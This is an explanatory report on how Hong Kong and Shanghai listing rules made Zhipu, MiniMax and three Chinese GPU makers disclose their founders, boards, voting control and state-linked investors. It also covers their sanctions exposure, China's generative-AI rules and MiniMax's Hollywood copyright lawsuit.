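# Founders, boards and shareholders of Zhipu, MiniMax, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX in their stock listings

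## How the listing rules make AI companies disclose who controls them

Five Chinese artificial intelligence companies first sold shares to the public between December 2025 and January 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run those models. As private companies, they had disclosed little about who owned them or how voting power was divided. To list, each had to publish a prospectus, a legal document that offers the shares and must disclose the company's business, owners, directors and risks.

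| Company | What it makes | Exchange | First trading day | Offer price | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | GPUs for AI and graphics | Shanghai, STAR Market | 5 December 2025 | RMB114.28 | about RMB8.0bn |
| MetaX | GPUs, mainly for data centres | Shanghai, STAR Market | 17 December 2025 | RMB104.66 | about RMB4.2bn |
| Biren | GPUs for data centres | Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | HK$19.60 | HK$5.58bn |
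| Zhipu | Language models, sold largely to organisations | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | HK$116.20 | HK$4.17bn |
| MiniMax | Language, video and speech models, and consumer apps | Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 | HK$165 | about HK$3.8bn (net, expected) |

The MiniMax sum is the company's forecast from when its offer opened, as reported by Liao (2025) in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. Small investors ordered about 2,348 times the number of Biren shares set aside for them, according to The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) gives a multiple of 1,159 for Zhipu, and etnet, a Hong Kong market-data service, gives 1,837 for MiniMax.

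### What goes into a prospectus, and who answers for it

A Hong Kong prospectus includes a biography of every director, with recent posts, shareholdings and family or business ties to other insiders. Executive directors run the company. Non-executive directors have no management job and often represent an investor, while independent non-executive directors must have no material tie to the company or its main shareholders. The company must also name anyone with 5% or more of the voting shares and describe its earlier funding rounds, including what investors paid. The threshold is also 5% under mainland rules, and a company listing there must trace control of the company to an individual or a state body.

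The 5% threshold matters for tracing state investment because a dozen local government funds with 2% each could together own nearly a quarter of a company without any of them reaching 5%.

In Hong Kong, the public usually sees a draft prospectus before the final one. After the exchange's listing hearing, the applicant publishes a post-hearing information pack, which is a near-final prospectus without the offer details. Specialist technology companies could file their earlier drafts confidentially, so for some of them the pack was the first public account of their ownership.

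Under Hong Kong law, investors who lose money on an untrue statement can sue the directors and anyone else who authorised the prospectus. The city's market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), takes no responsibility for the contents. Mainland law goes further in one respect, because the company is liable for false statements regardless of fault, and its controllers, directors, executives and sponsor share the liability unless they can prove they were not at fault. The sponsor is the investment bank that vets the company and recommends it to the exchange. CITIC Securities pledged in its sponsor's letter for Moore Threads, *发行保荐书* (2025), to compensate investors for losses from any false record, misleading statement or major omission in its documents.

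### Why risk factors are weak evidence

The company and its bank can be sued if the risk section leaves out a warning. An unnecessary warning only adds a paragraph, so lawyers include everything they can think of.

In its letter on Moore Threads, for example, CITIC Securities listed fifteen risks, the second being that the Shanghai exchange might issue a delisting warning. That happens when a loss-making company's annual revenue falls below RMB100 million, or when its net assets turn negative. Moore Threads had revenue of RMB702 million in the first half of 2025. The bank described the circumstances that could lead to delisting as "extreme", and used the same qualifier for a collapse in revenue under tighter US trade restrictions. In the next part of the letter, it concluded that the company had good prospects and would keep growing fast, so it would be a mistake to read the delisting paragraph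 as a forecast.

Some prospectus warnings come from the exchange rather than the company. Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C, Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology companies, and the exchange prescribes a warning on the cover of such prospectuses that these businesses are difficult to value. According to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026), the exchange's July 2026 rule changes dropped the warning for companies that could also pass the ordinary financial tests.

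The facts included with each risk disclosure are much better evidence than the surrounding statements about what "may" or "could" happen, because they describe the past, the sponsor is liable for them, and anyone can check them against later accounts. For example, Moore Threads' five largest customers brought in more than 80% of its revenue in every period that CITIC Securities covered. Purchases from related parties rose from 1.2% of all purchases in 2022 to 36% in 2024. Prepayments, mostly to suppliers of materials, rose from RMB48 million at the end of 2022 to RMB1.13 billion in mid-2025.

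One risk is being placed on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which nobody may supply goods or technology under US export rules without a licence. The rules also cover some products made outside the United States with American technology, so a chip designer on the list can lose access to a foreign factory. Being on the list restricts supply to the company but does not by itself forbid anyone to buy its shares.

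### Chapter 18C, step by step

To list in Hong Kong by the ordinary route, a company needs profits or substantial revenue. Even the test that requires neither profit nor positive cash flow requires HK$500 million of revenue in the latest year. Technology companies that fall short can apply to list under Chapter 18C, in force since March 2023, whose eligible fields include AI and semiconductors.

An applicant must first show three financial years in its current business under substantially the same management. Its revenue then determines its category, and most of the other conditions depend on that category. The table uses the rule text from HKEX (2023), the exchange's operator, updated with the lower market-value thresholds in HKEX's *Joint Announcement of the SFC and the Exchange* (2024). The lower thresholds run from September 2024 to August 2027, so they applied to all three Hong Kong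 listings.

| Condition | Commercial company | Pre-commercial company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the last audited year | HK$250m or more | under HK$250m |
| Market value at listing | at least HK$4bn | at least HK$8bn |
| Research and development as a share of operating spending | at least 15% | at least 30%, or 50% if revenue is under HK$150m |
| Combined stake of qualifying outside investors, for a company worth HK$30bn or more | at least 10% | at least 15% |
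| Lock-up on controlling shareholders, founders, executives and key technical staff | 12 months | 24 months |
| Lock-up on early outside investors covered by the exchange's guidance | 6 months | 12 months |

A pre-commercial company must also set out a credible path to HK$250 million of revenue and hold enough cash to cover 125% of its costs for the next twelve months.

Nobody can value these companies from profits, so the exchange relies on large, professional outside investors having put in their own money. Its benchmark is two to five "sophisticated independent investors" who invested at least a year before the application. Together they should hold 10% of the company or have invested HK$1.5 billion, and at least two of them should each hold 3% or have invested HK$450 million. A fund with HK$15 billion under management normally counts as sophisticated, and so does a major firm in the applicant's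 supply chain. Founders and controlling shareholders do not count as independent, and normally neither does anyone who has agreed to vote with them. The criteria contain no general bar on state ownership, so a large government fund can serve as the independent check on the price.

MiniMax listed as a pre-commercial company under the short name MINIMAX-WP. The P marks that category, and the W marks weighted voting rights, which give founders' shares more votes than ordinary shares. Zhipu and Biren listed as commercial companies. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was RMB312.4 million, or roughly HK$330 million, according to prospectus figures reproduced by uSMART, a Hong Kong broker. Biren's was about US$46.5 million, or about HK$360 million. All three were still at an early stage commercially, and Zhipu's loss that year was more than nine times its revenue.

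Whether a company is listed as commercial or pre-commercial determines when its lock-ups on share sales end. The founders of Zhipu and Biren may not sell until January 2027. At listing, MiniMax's founders were barred from selling until January 2028, but a pre-commercial company can apply to leave that category once it reports audited revenue above the threshold. Its lock-ups then end on the commercial timetable or 30 days after it announces the change, whichever is later.

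The table is slightly misleading about early investors. Zhipu and Biren are mainland companies, and China's Company Law bars shareholders from transferring shares issued before a public offering for a year after listing. Their early investors therefore could not sell those shares for twelve months, regardless of what Chapter 18C allowed. MiniMax's parent is a Cayman Islands company, so that law does not apply to it.

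Under HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026), companies that pass an ordinary financial test may now choose to list under Chapter 18C. In January 2026 they could not, so a Chapter 18C listing at that date also shows that the company had failed every ordinary test.

### The STAR Market's rules for companies without profits

The STAR Market is the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. An ordinary applicant has to meet one of five standards:

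1. An expected market value of RMB1 billion, with either two profitable years totalling RMB50 million or one profitable year and RMB100 million of revenue.
2. RMB1.5 billion, with RMB200 million of revenue in the last year and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years.
3. RMB2 billion, with RMB300 million of revenue and RMB100 million of operating cash flow over three years.
4. RMB3 billion, with RMB300 million of revenue.
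5. RMB4 billion and no revenue minimum, for companies with a promising product and, where the law demands it, official approval.

Only the first standard involves profit. In 2024 Moore Threads lost RMB1.62 billion on revenue of RMB438 million and spent RMB1.36 billion on research, so it meets the second standard by a wide margin.

In June 2025 the national regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, announced a growth tier inside the STAR Market, and the exchange opened it in July. Companies that list without profits go into the tier, and their short names carry the letter U. The tier is mostly a label, since these companies must still meet one of the market's five listing standards. A new entrant leaves the tier once its accounts meet the profit conditions of the first standard. Individual investors must sign a separate risk statement before buying new entrants' shares.

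A mainland applicant must identify its actual controller, the person who directs the company in practice through shares, agreements or other arrangements, or explain why it has none. It must also show that control is stable. For Moore Threads' listing, CITIC Securities had to certify that the actual controller had not changed in two years and that no serious ownership dispute threatened that control.

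An actual controller may not sell pre-offering shares for 36 months after listing. If the company is still losing money, the ban covers three full financial years, so for a December 2025 listing it lasts until the end of 2028. In each of the next two years, the controller may sell no more than 2% of the company's total shares until the company turns a profit. A company cannot avoid the ban by declaring that nobody controls it, because the 36-month ban then applies to its largest shareholders, starting with the largest and continuing until their combined holdings reach 51% of the shares.

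### Two tests of control

In a hypothetical company, Northlake AI, the founder owns 10% of the shares. Two co-founders together own 13% and have signed an agreement to act in concert, which requires them to vote as the founder decides if the three disagree. An employee shareholding platform, a partnership that holds staff shares, owns another 12%, and the founder casts its votes. The founder therefore controls 35% of the votes with a 10% stake.

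Hong Kong defines a controlling shareholder as a person or group able to exercise 30% or more of the votes at general meetings, or to control the composition of most of the board, as quoted in Charltons' *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Publishes Listing Decision on Controlling Shareholders’ Post-IPO Lock-up*. The prospectus would list Northlake's founder, co-founders and platform as one controlling group. Controlling shareholders are subject to a lock-up and extra disclosure, and control must have been continuous before the listing.

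The same 35% is also enough on the STAR Market, where directing more than 30% of the votes counts as control. The founder alone could be the actual controller there, through the concert agreement and the platform.

The two tests can give different results when the founder has fewer votes. Suppose Northlake's co-founders let their agreement lapse before the listing, leaving the founder with 22% of the votes and the next largest shareholder with 6%. In Hong Kong, Northlake no longer has a controlling shareholder unless the founder can pick most of the board. In Shanghai, the company and its sponsor must still consider whether 22% is enough to sway shareholder resolutions, or whether the founder decides senior appointments and major business. Because the other shares are so scattered, 22% may well be enough. A company with "no controlling shareholder" in its Hong Kong prospectus may therefore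 still be run by a founder whose votes fall below the threshold.

Share sales can also push a group below the 30% threshold. If the founder again holds 35% and Northlake issues new shares worth 14% of its enlarged capital, the group's stake falls to 30.1%. If the underwriters then use their option to sell 15% more shares than planned, it drops to about 29.5%. In the case Charltons described, a shareholder fell below the threshold this way shortly after listing, and the exchange still held it to the lock-up.

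Chapter 18C closes part of the gap by barring founders from selling their shares for a set period after listing, however many votes they hold. If Northlake listed in Hong Kong as a commercial company, its founder with 22% would have to wait one year to sell, compared with at least three years in Shanghai as an actual controller.

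## Zhipu: founders, state-linked investors and regulatory disclosures

Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, both computer science professors there, worked on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The group also ran AMiner, a search service for academic papers and their authors. The company, whose registered English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, was founded in 2019. Tang is its founder and chief scientist. Liu Debing chairs the board, Zhang Peng is chief executive, and Li is a non-executive director.

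### How Tang shares control without a board seat

In December 2025 Knowledge Atlas Technology named nine directors and proposed directors. Tang was not one of them, but he has power through the shareholders' meeting, which elects the directors. Tang Ying, who was on the list, is a different person.

On 5 April 2023 Tang, Liu, Li, Zhang and Xu Bin, another Tsinghua computer scientist, agreed to act in concert with three partnerships, Beijing Lianpai, Huihui and Zhideng. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), the agreement lasts as long as any of them holds or controls shares. Hong Kong law treats each member as having an interest in the whole group's shares. The announcement names no member who decides when they disagree, so on this evidence Tang shares control with the others.

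He may also owe a director's duties even without a seat on the board. Since July 2024, China's Company Law has applied those duties to controlling shareholders and actual controllers who run a company's affairs without being directors.

Chang and Li (2025) reported in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* that Zhipu hired the investment bank CICC in March 2025 and made a pre-listing filing in April. According to that filing, Tang held 7.41% directly, while Liu held 0.26% directly and 17.40% through a platform, giving them 25.07% together. The other members of their group brought its total to 36.96%. The group's share has fallen at every step since.

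| Date | Shares in issue | Tang's own stake | Founders' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 filing | – | 7.41% | 36.96% |
| Just before the offering | 402.8m | 6.66% | 33.03% |
| Listing, 8 January 2026 | 440.2m | 6.10% | 30.22% |
| After the over-allotment, 4 February 2026 | 445.8m | 6.02% | 29.84% |
| After the placing, 13 July 2026 | 465.6m | 5.76% | 28.57% |

All percentages are of the whole company, and the later figures for Tang assume he still holds the 26.8 million shares he had at listing. Zhipu's share capital grew by 11% during 2025, according to balance-sheet figures on etnet, and this dilution, mostly from new investors, explains nearly all of the first drop.

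At listing, the group was 0.22 percentage points above Hong Kong's 30% threshold for a controlling shareholder. It fell below the threshold four weeks later, when the underwriters exercised their option on 5.6 million extra shares. The prospectus had described the group's eight people and partnerships under the heading "Controlling Shareholders", but by July the company was calling them its "Single Largest Group of Shareholders".

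The change of label has less practical effect than it suggests. Electing a director takes a simple majority of the votes at the meeting, so a group with 28.57% can elect one alone if fewer than 57% of the shares vote. Changing the articles takes two-thirds of the votes, so the group can block a change alone unless turnout exceeds about 86%.

Further share sales could weaken it, though. In June 2026 shareholders authorised the board to issue up to 89.2 million new shares without asking them again, and the July placing used 19.8 million of those. If the board issued the rest, the group would have about 24.9%.

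Zhipu has two classes of ordinary share, H shares that trade in Hong Kong and unlisted shares. etnet gives two percentages for each large holder. Liu has 20.82% of the company and 40.81% of the unlisted shares, while Tang has 6.10% and 11.95%. Mistaking the second figure for a share of the company roughly doubles the founders' apparent holdings. The group's 54.8% of the unlisted shares amounted to only 27.6% of all shares in July.

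Liu's 20.82% is also too large to come from his April holdings alone, since dilution would have cut those from 17.66% to about 14.5% by listing day. The larger figure most likely includes further partnerships in the group whose votes he controls.

### The board, seat by seat

| Director | Seat | Tie to a shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Executive, chairman | Founders' group |
| Zhang Peng | Executive, chief executive | Founders' group |
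| Zhang Xiaohan | Executive | Not a party to the voting agreement |
| Li Juanzi | Non-executive | Founders' group |
| Li Jiaqing | Non-executive | President of Legend Capital, which held 6.16% at listing |
| Wang Meng | Non-executive | None given in the company's board lists |
| Yang Qiang | Independent | – |
| Xie Deren | Independent | – |
| Tang Ying, replaced by Xu Wenming by July 2026 | Independent | – |

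Three of the nine directors belong to the founders' group. Zhang Xiaohan works under two of them, but even with her vote the group would be one short of a majority. Xie is an accounting professor at Tsinghua, where Tang and Li Juanzi made their careers. Sharing an employer with the founders does not by itself disqualify an independent director in Hong Kong.

### State money

Legend Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm, was Zhipu's largest outside shareholder at listing. It manages a fund for China's national social security reserve that invested in Zhipu in 2023, so some of the 6.16% stake that appears under Legend's name is probably state pension money. Beijing's municipal AI fund invested in 2024.

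Four more cities followed in 2025:

| City | Investor | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | City investment funds | March 2025 | over RMB1bn |
| Zhuhai | Huafa, a state-owned conglomerate | March 2025 | RMB500m |
| Chengdu | A fund of its high-tech zone | March 2025 | RMB300m |
| Shanghai | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group | July 2025 | RMB1bn |

That is RMB2.8 billion, about a third of the RMB8.36 billion Zhipu raised in all eight rounds before listing. It bought much less than a third of the company, because late investors paid far more per share. All the new shares Zhipu issued in 2025 came to about 9% of the company at listing, so the four cities' combined stake cannot be larger than that unless they also bought existing shares.

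Hong Kong's 5% disclosure threshold applies to each class of shares, so some investors with less than 5% of a company must still disclose their holdings. JSC International Investment Fund owns 2.7% of Zhipu but appears on etnet's list because it holds 5.6% of the H shares.

OpenAI, a competitor, said in June 2025 that Zhipu's leaders often met Communist Party officials and that the company had received more than US$1.4 billion in state-backed investment. But according to Zhipu's prospectus, its eight funding rounds raised less than US$1.2 billion in total, including private money, so OpenAI's figure can only be right if it also includes loans or other support.

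Before the listing, investors could require Zhipu to buy back their shares in some circumstances. Accountants therefore booked the investments as debt, which is the main reason the company had negative equity of RMB8.1 billion at the end of 2025. Zhipu said in its prospectus that all the pre-listing investors' special rights would end at listing. By June 2026 it had positive equity of RMB4.4 billion, according to etnet. The offering raised less than RMB5 billion, far too little to explain a swing of RMB12.5 billion, so the buy-back rights seem to have ended, leaving the state-linked funds with only their votes.

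Zhipu has also had government help not recorded in its share register. It is a tenant of Cyberport, a technology park that the Hong Kong government owns. In Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), Liu thanked the government and the park for their foresight and full support.

### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine subsidiaries to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. It said they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but cited no particular project or customer. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It also said that it had mastered all the technology behind its models and expected no substantial effect on its business.

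Zhipu took the same position in the prospectus. It wrote that it had "not relied" on any item covered by US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025, so the listing had caused no material harm and would cause none in the near future. The directors made this conditional on Washington not widening the restrictions.

This is narrower than a claim to have used no American chips, because a company can rent servers that contain them without buying any. Judging by its accounts, Zhipu appears to rent most of its computing power. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* shows that capital expenditure fell from RMB462 million to RMB75 million, while research spending rose by 45% to RMB3.18 billion. Zhipu warned investors about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would extend export controls to cloud services. If the company depends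 on rented American chips, that bill is a bigger threat to it than the Entity List has been.

The prospectus gives less detail about suppliers. The five largest accounted for 50.2% of purchases in the first half of 2025, and the largest for 13.4%. Zhipu warned that sanctions on a supplier could also hurt its own business.

By March 2026, Knowledge Atlas Technology was short of computing power. It said the shortage began in February and attributed it to demand, especially from users of OpenClaw, a program that lets models carry out long tasks on a computer. It raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% and promised more work on Chinese chips. It reported that its finished models already ran about as efficiently on those chips as on the best international ones, but made no such comparison for training new models, which is harder on the hardware.

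### American investors: barred in January, invited in July

A separate US Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, limits American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies, including AI. It requires investors to report some deals and bans others. Zhipu's sanctions lawyers advised that its business would ordinarily put it in the reporting category. But because Zhipu was on the Entity List, Americans could not buy its shares before they were publicly traded, apart from narrow exemptions.

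The company therefore barred both "U.S. persons", as defined in American securities law, and "United States persons", as defined in the Treasury rule, from its January offering. The two groups overlap, and the second includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. Zhipu warned in the prospectus that excluding these investors could lower the share price and make the shares harder to trade.

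The July placing differed in allowing sales inside the United States, to qualified institutional buyers (large professional investors), as well as abroad. Zhipu gave no reason for the change, but the legal advice in its prospectus points to a likely one. The Treasury rule exempts publicly traded securities, even those of a company on the Entity List. Zhipu's H shares had been trading for six months, and the placing could not close until the exchange had agreed to list the new shares.

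| | January offering | July placing |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 43.0m, including the over-allotment | 19.8m |
| Price | HK$116.20 | HK$1,588 |
| Net proceeds | HK$4.9bn | HK$31.4bn |
| American buyers | Barred | Large institutions allowed |

Zhipu's placing raised more than six times as much money as its January IPO, from fewer than half as many shares. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) valued the company at HK$51.8 billion at the IPO offer price. At the placing price it was worth about HK$739 billion, even though buyers got a 13% discount to the previous day's close. Zhipu had spent over 93% of the January money by the end of June. It plans to spend the new money by the end of 2027 on research, computing power, expansion, acquisitions and general purposes.

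### Chinese rules on generative AI

China regulates chatbots mainly through the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, and older rules on algorithms. These rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China.

A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the algorithm's type and use and the company's own assessment of its risks.

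The security assessment is more demanding, and in practice it comes before launch. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the provider has to test:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.
- It draws test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
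- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

The regulator's provincial office reviews the results before its national office does. Zhipu's chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, was in the first group of services to open to the public under this system, on 31 August 2023.

Providers' content duties continue after launch. They must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or discriminates, among other things. When they find illegal output, they must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the regulator. Much of the testing therefore concerns political speech, and outsiders can learn little from it about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

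Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a mark that users can notice, and the file's metadata to identify the provider. Platforms check the metadata and label suspected AI content.

Zhipu stated in its listing documents that its models had needed no regulatory approval. This is hard to reconcile with the review its chatbot went through, unless one relies on the legal distinction between a filing and a licence, and a regulator that can hold up a filing has much the same power as one that grants licences. The company also reported that it did not need a cybersecurity review for the share offering and that no authority had classed it as an operator of critical infrastructure.

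Zhipu was more candid about data, admitting that it could not guarantee to filter or anonymise everything it took from vendors and public sources. In May 2025 a cybersecurity centre under China's police ministry named Zhipu Qingyan among apps that had collected more personal information than users had agreed to. Zhipu reported no material intellectual property infringement claims up to the listing.

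Much of Zhipu's business may fall outside the Interim Measures on generative AI. Installing models on customers' own computers brought in 74% of revenue in 2025, and the Measures do not apply when an organisation uses a model only internally.

### Safety pledges

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. MiniMax joined later, but the chipmakers Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX did not sign. Signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish a framework explaining this by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

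In December 2024, Zhipu and sixteen other companies also signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese pledge to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about what their systems can do. This pledge is easier to keep than the Seoul one because it has no risk thresholds and no promise to stop.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu an F in its July 2025 safety index and a D that December. Because such indexes rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, they miss much of what Chinese developers do privately to satisfy regulators, but they are a fair way to judge whether Zhipu has kept a promise to publish.

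Zhipu warned in its prospectus that people might misuse its technology and that its safeguards might fail. It also listed among its main risks the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would never be developed.

Zhipu's leaders have emphasised speed in their messages to investors in 2026. In the business review and outlook accompanying the March results, they reduced the commercial value of general intelligence to a formula, the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) that customers consume. They set no limit on dangerous capabilities. When the placing closed in July, Tang's message was that "we need to break through upwards", according to the translated headline of Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026).

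## MiniMax: founder control, overseas products and the Hollywood copyright suit

Yan Junjie controls about 71% of the votes at MiniMax by himself, with a quarter of the shares, whereas Zhipu's founders needed an agreement among eight people and partnerships to control 28.57%. MiniMax was founded in 2021 and is based in Shanghai. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it had 415 full-time employees at the end of that year. Two-thirds of its revenue came from apps such as Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from text prompts, and Talkie and Xingye, in which users chat with AI characters.

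### The board

Four of MiniMax's nine directors are executives, and three of them once worked at SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI company known for facial recognition. Their biographies are in the *Directors and Senior Management* chapter of MiniMax's post-hearing information pack.

Yan is founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He spent more than six years at SenseTime, where he was a vice president and deputy head of the research institute. Yun Yeyi worked there from 2017 to January 2022, first on fundraising and later as head of strategy. She was MiniMax's chief operating officer until March 2026, when she became president. Zhou Yucong, who leads research on visual models, spent 15 months at SenseTime and then more than two years at Huawei. Zhao Pengyu, who leads research on language models, came from a streaming-technology company rather than SenseTime. He and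 Zhou joined the board in June 2025.

Two non-executive directors work for shareholders. Chen Yingjie is a managing director in Alibaba's strategic investment department, and Liu Wei is co-founder and president of miHoYo, the developer of the game *Genshin Impact*.

The three independent directors are Huang Guobin, who used to run J.P. Morgan's investment banking business in China; Wang Pengcheng, an accounting professor; and Zhu Huaxing, a physicist at Peking University. Wang chairs the audit committee. He was a managing partner at Ernst & Young, MiniMax's auditor, until June 2022. Hong Kong's governance code bars former partners of a company's auditor from its audit committee for two years after they leave the firm, and Wang had left more than three years before MiniMax listed.

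### Ten votes a share

MiniMax has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and only Yan and Yun hold them.

MiniMax's *Share Capital*, another chapter of the pack, shows that the company would have 198.96 million Class A shares and 81.10 million Class B shares once the early investors' preferred shares had converted. The planned offer would add about 25.39 million Class A shares at listing. Yan controls 74.10 million Class B shares and 5 million Class A shares.

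- His share of the company was 79.1 million out of 305.4 million shares, or 25.9%.
- His Class B shares gave him 741.0 million votes and his Class A shares 5.0 million. That made 746.0 million out of 1,035.4 million, or 72.1%.

In its annual report, MiniMax gave slightly lower figures, 25.22% of the shares and 71.49% of the votes. Yan had sold no shares, but there were 8.2 million more Class A shares than in the calculation above. Enlarging the offer by 15% and then selling another 15% of the enlarged total would add almost exactly that number. If MiniMax did this, it sold about 33.6 million shares for HK$5.5 billion before costs, well above the HK$3.8 billion net that it forecast when the offer opened.

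The table uses the annual report's share counts and leaves out unexercised options.

| Holder | Share of the company, and of votes on reserved matters | Share of ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Yun Yeyi | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Alibaba | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| miHoYo | 5.1% | 1.5% |

Alibaba had 13.66% of the shares and 3.64% of the ordinary votes before the offering. Its stake then shrank, but its share of the votes rose slightly because 5 million of Yan's Class B shares became Class A shares at listing. Alibaba also seems to have bought about 1.4 million shares in the offering.

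Dilution threatens Yan much less than it threatens Zhipu's founders. MiniMax could issue another 448 million Class A shares, more than all its existing shares, before he lost his majority.

### What the extra votes cannot decide

On five reserved matters, every share has one vote:

- changing the company's constitution
- changing the rights attached to a class of shares
- appointing or removing an independent director
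- appointing or removing the auditor
- winding the company up voluntarily

Yan therefore cannot choose the three independent directors alone. He can choose the other six, a majority of the board, and the directors from Alibaba and miHoYo need his votes to stay. Eight of the nine directors were due for re-election at the first annual meeting after the listing. Yan could decide five of those elections alone, but not the three for the independent seats.

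The reserved matters also protect Yan to some extent. To abolish the Class B shares, outside shareholders would have to change the constitution, which takes a special majority. If that is three-quarters of the votes cast, Yan's 25.2% is enough to block the change at any turnout. If it is two-thirds, he can block it alone if fewer than about 76% of the shares vote.

A founder's extra votes end if the founder dies or leaves the board, or if the exchange judges the founder incapacitated or unfit to be a director. They also end if the founder transfers the shares or their votes, with some permitted exceptions. Most of Yan's Class B shares are in a trust he set up for his own benefit, according to MiniMax's *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*. The exchange allows this for estate or tax planning, but the extra votes end if the trust stops meeting the exchange's conditions.

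If Yan left the board and Yun stayed, his share of ordinary votes would fall from 71.5% to 21.0%, while hers would rise from 6.7% to 18.6%. No other shareholder can outvote him on whether he keeps his seat, so he can choose when to leave, barring death, incapacity or a ruling by the exchange.

### Who checks the founder

The three independent directors form a corporate governance committee, which Zhu chairs. Every year it must confirm that Yan and Yun are still directors and have kept to the rules on their extra votes. It also reviews conflicts of interest between them and the company, and reports at least twice a year. Dealings with two Shanghai companies that Yan controls, both set up in April 2025, are an obvious subject for review. MiniMax must also keep an outside compliance adviser permanently.

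The committee makes recommendations to a board whose majority Yan can choose. The committee's main strength is that he cannot use his ten-vote shares to replace its members.

Hong Kong's governance code expects companies to have different people as chairman and chief executive, or to explain why they don't. MiniMax's board justified combining the roles with the usual reasons, "consistent leadership" and faster, more effective planning, and said the balance of power would not suffer. But the chairman leads the board, which supervises the chief executive and may have to dismiss him. If shareholdings were scattered, a majority of shareholders could still force him out, but MiniMax's chief executive himself controls a majority of the votes, so combining the jobs removes one of the few remaining checks on him.

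### Alibaba's several roles, and state money

Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, and one of its executives, Chen, sits on MiniMax's board. Alibaba's subsidiaries were together one of MiniMax's five largest suppliers in 2025. Alibaba also buys access to MiniMax's models, under an agreement capped at US$650,000 for 2026, and develops a competing family of models, Qwen. MiniMax reported that, to the board's knowledge, no director had an interest in a competing business in 2025. That can be correct only if Chen's senior job at Alibaba does not count as such an interest.

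Government investors are much less visible at MiniMax than at Zhipu. The outside investors with more than 5% of the Class A shares are Alibaba, miHoYo, funds under the venture capital firm IDG, and two partnerships whose general partners belong to Colm O'Connell. None appears to be a Chinese state fund or a state-owned enterprise. But government investors could hold stakes below the 5% threshold, which equals about 3.7% of the whole company. The register also shows who controls a partnership's votes, but not necessarily who supplied its money.

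### The studios' lawsuit

On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in federal court in California over Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025) valued the company at about US$3 billion.

The studios claim that MiniMax infringed directly by copying their characters, both in training its models and in the images and videos the models produce. They also claim secondary infringement, which would make MiniMax liable for what its users make. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters in its ads. The studios say it continued after they sent a letter demanding that it stop.

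MiniMax, citing the consultancy CIC, told investors that its conduct on intellectual property was generally in line with its peers'. It also pointed to its user terms, which forbid infringing content, and to its procedure for removing material when a rights holder complains. None of this addresses the main allegation. Copyright law has no general exception for common industry practice, and takedown procedures are designed for material that users upload, whereas Hailuo's own model generates these pictures.

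MiniMax estimated that it could owe up to US$75 million. The complaint lists about 500 registered films and programmes, and American law allows up to US$150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. The ordinary maximum of US$30,000 per work would give US$15 million. MiniMax described the US$75 million, together with an injunction, as the worst case based on the studios' allegations. But the studios could add works, or instead seek their actual losses and MiniMax's profits, which have no fixed ceiling.

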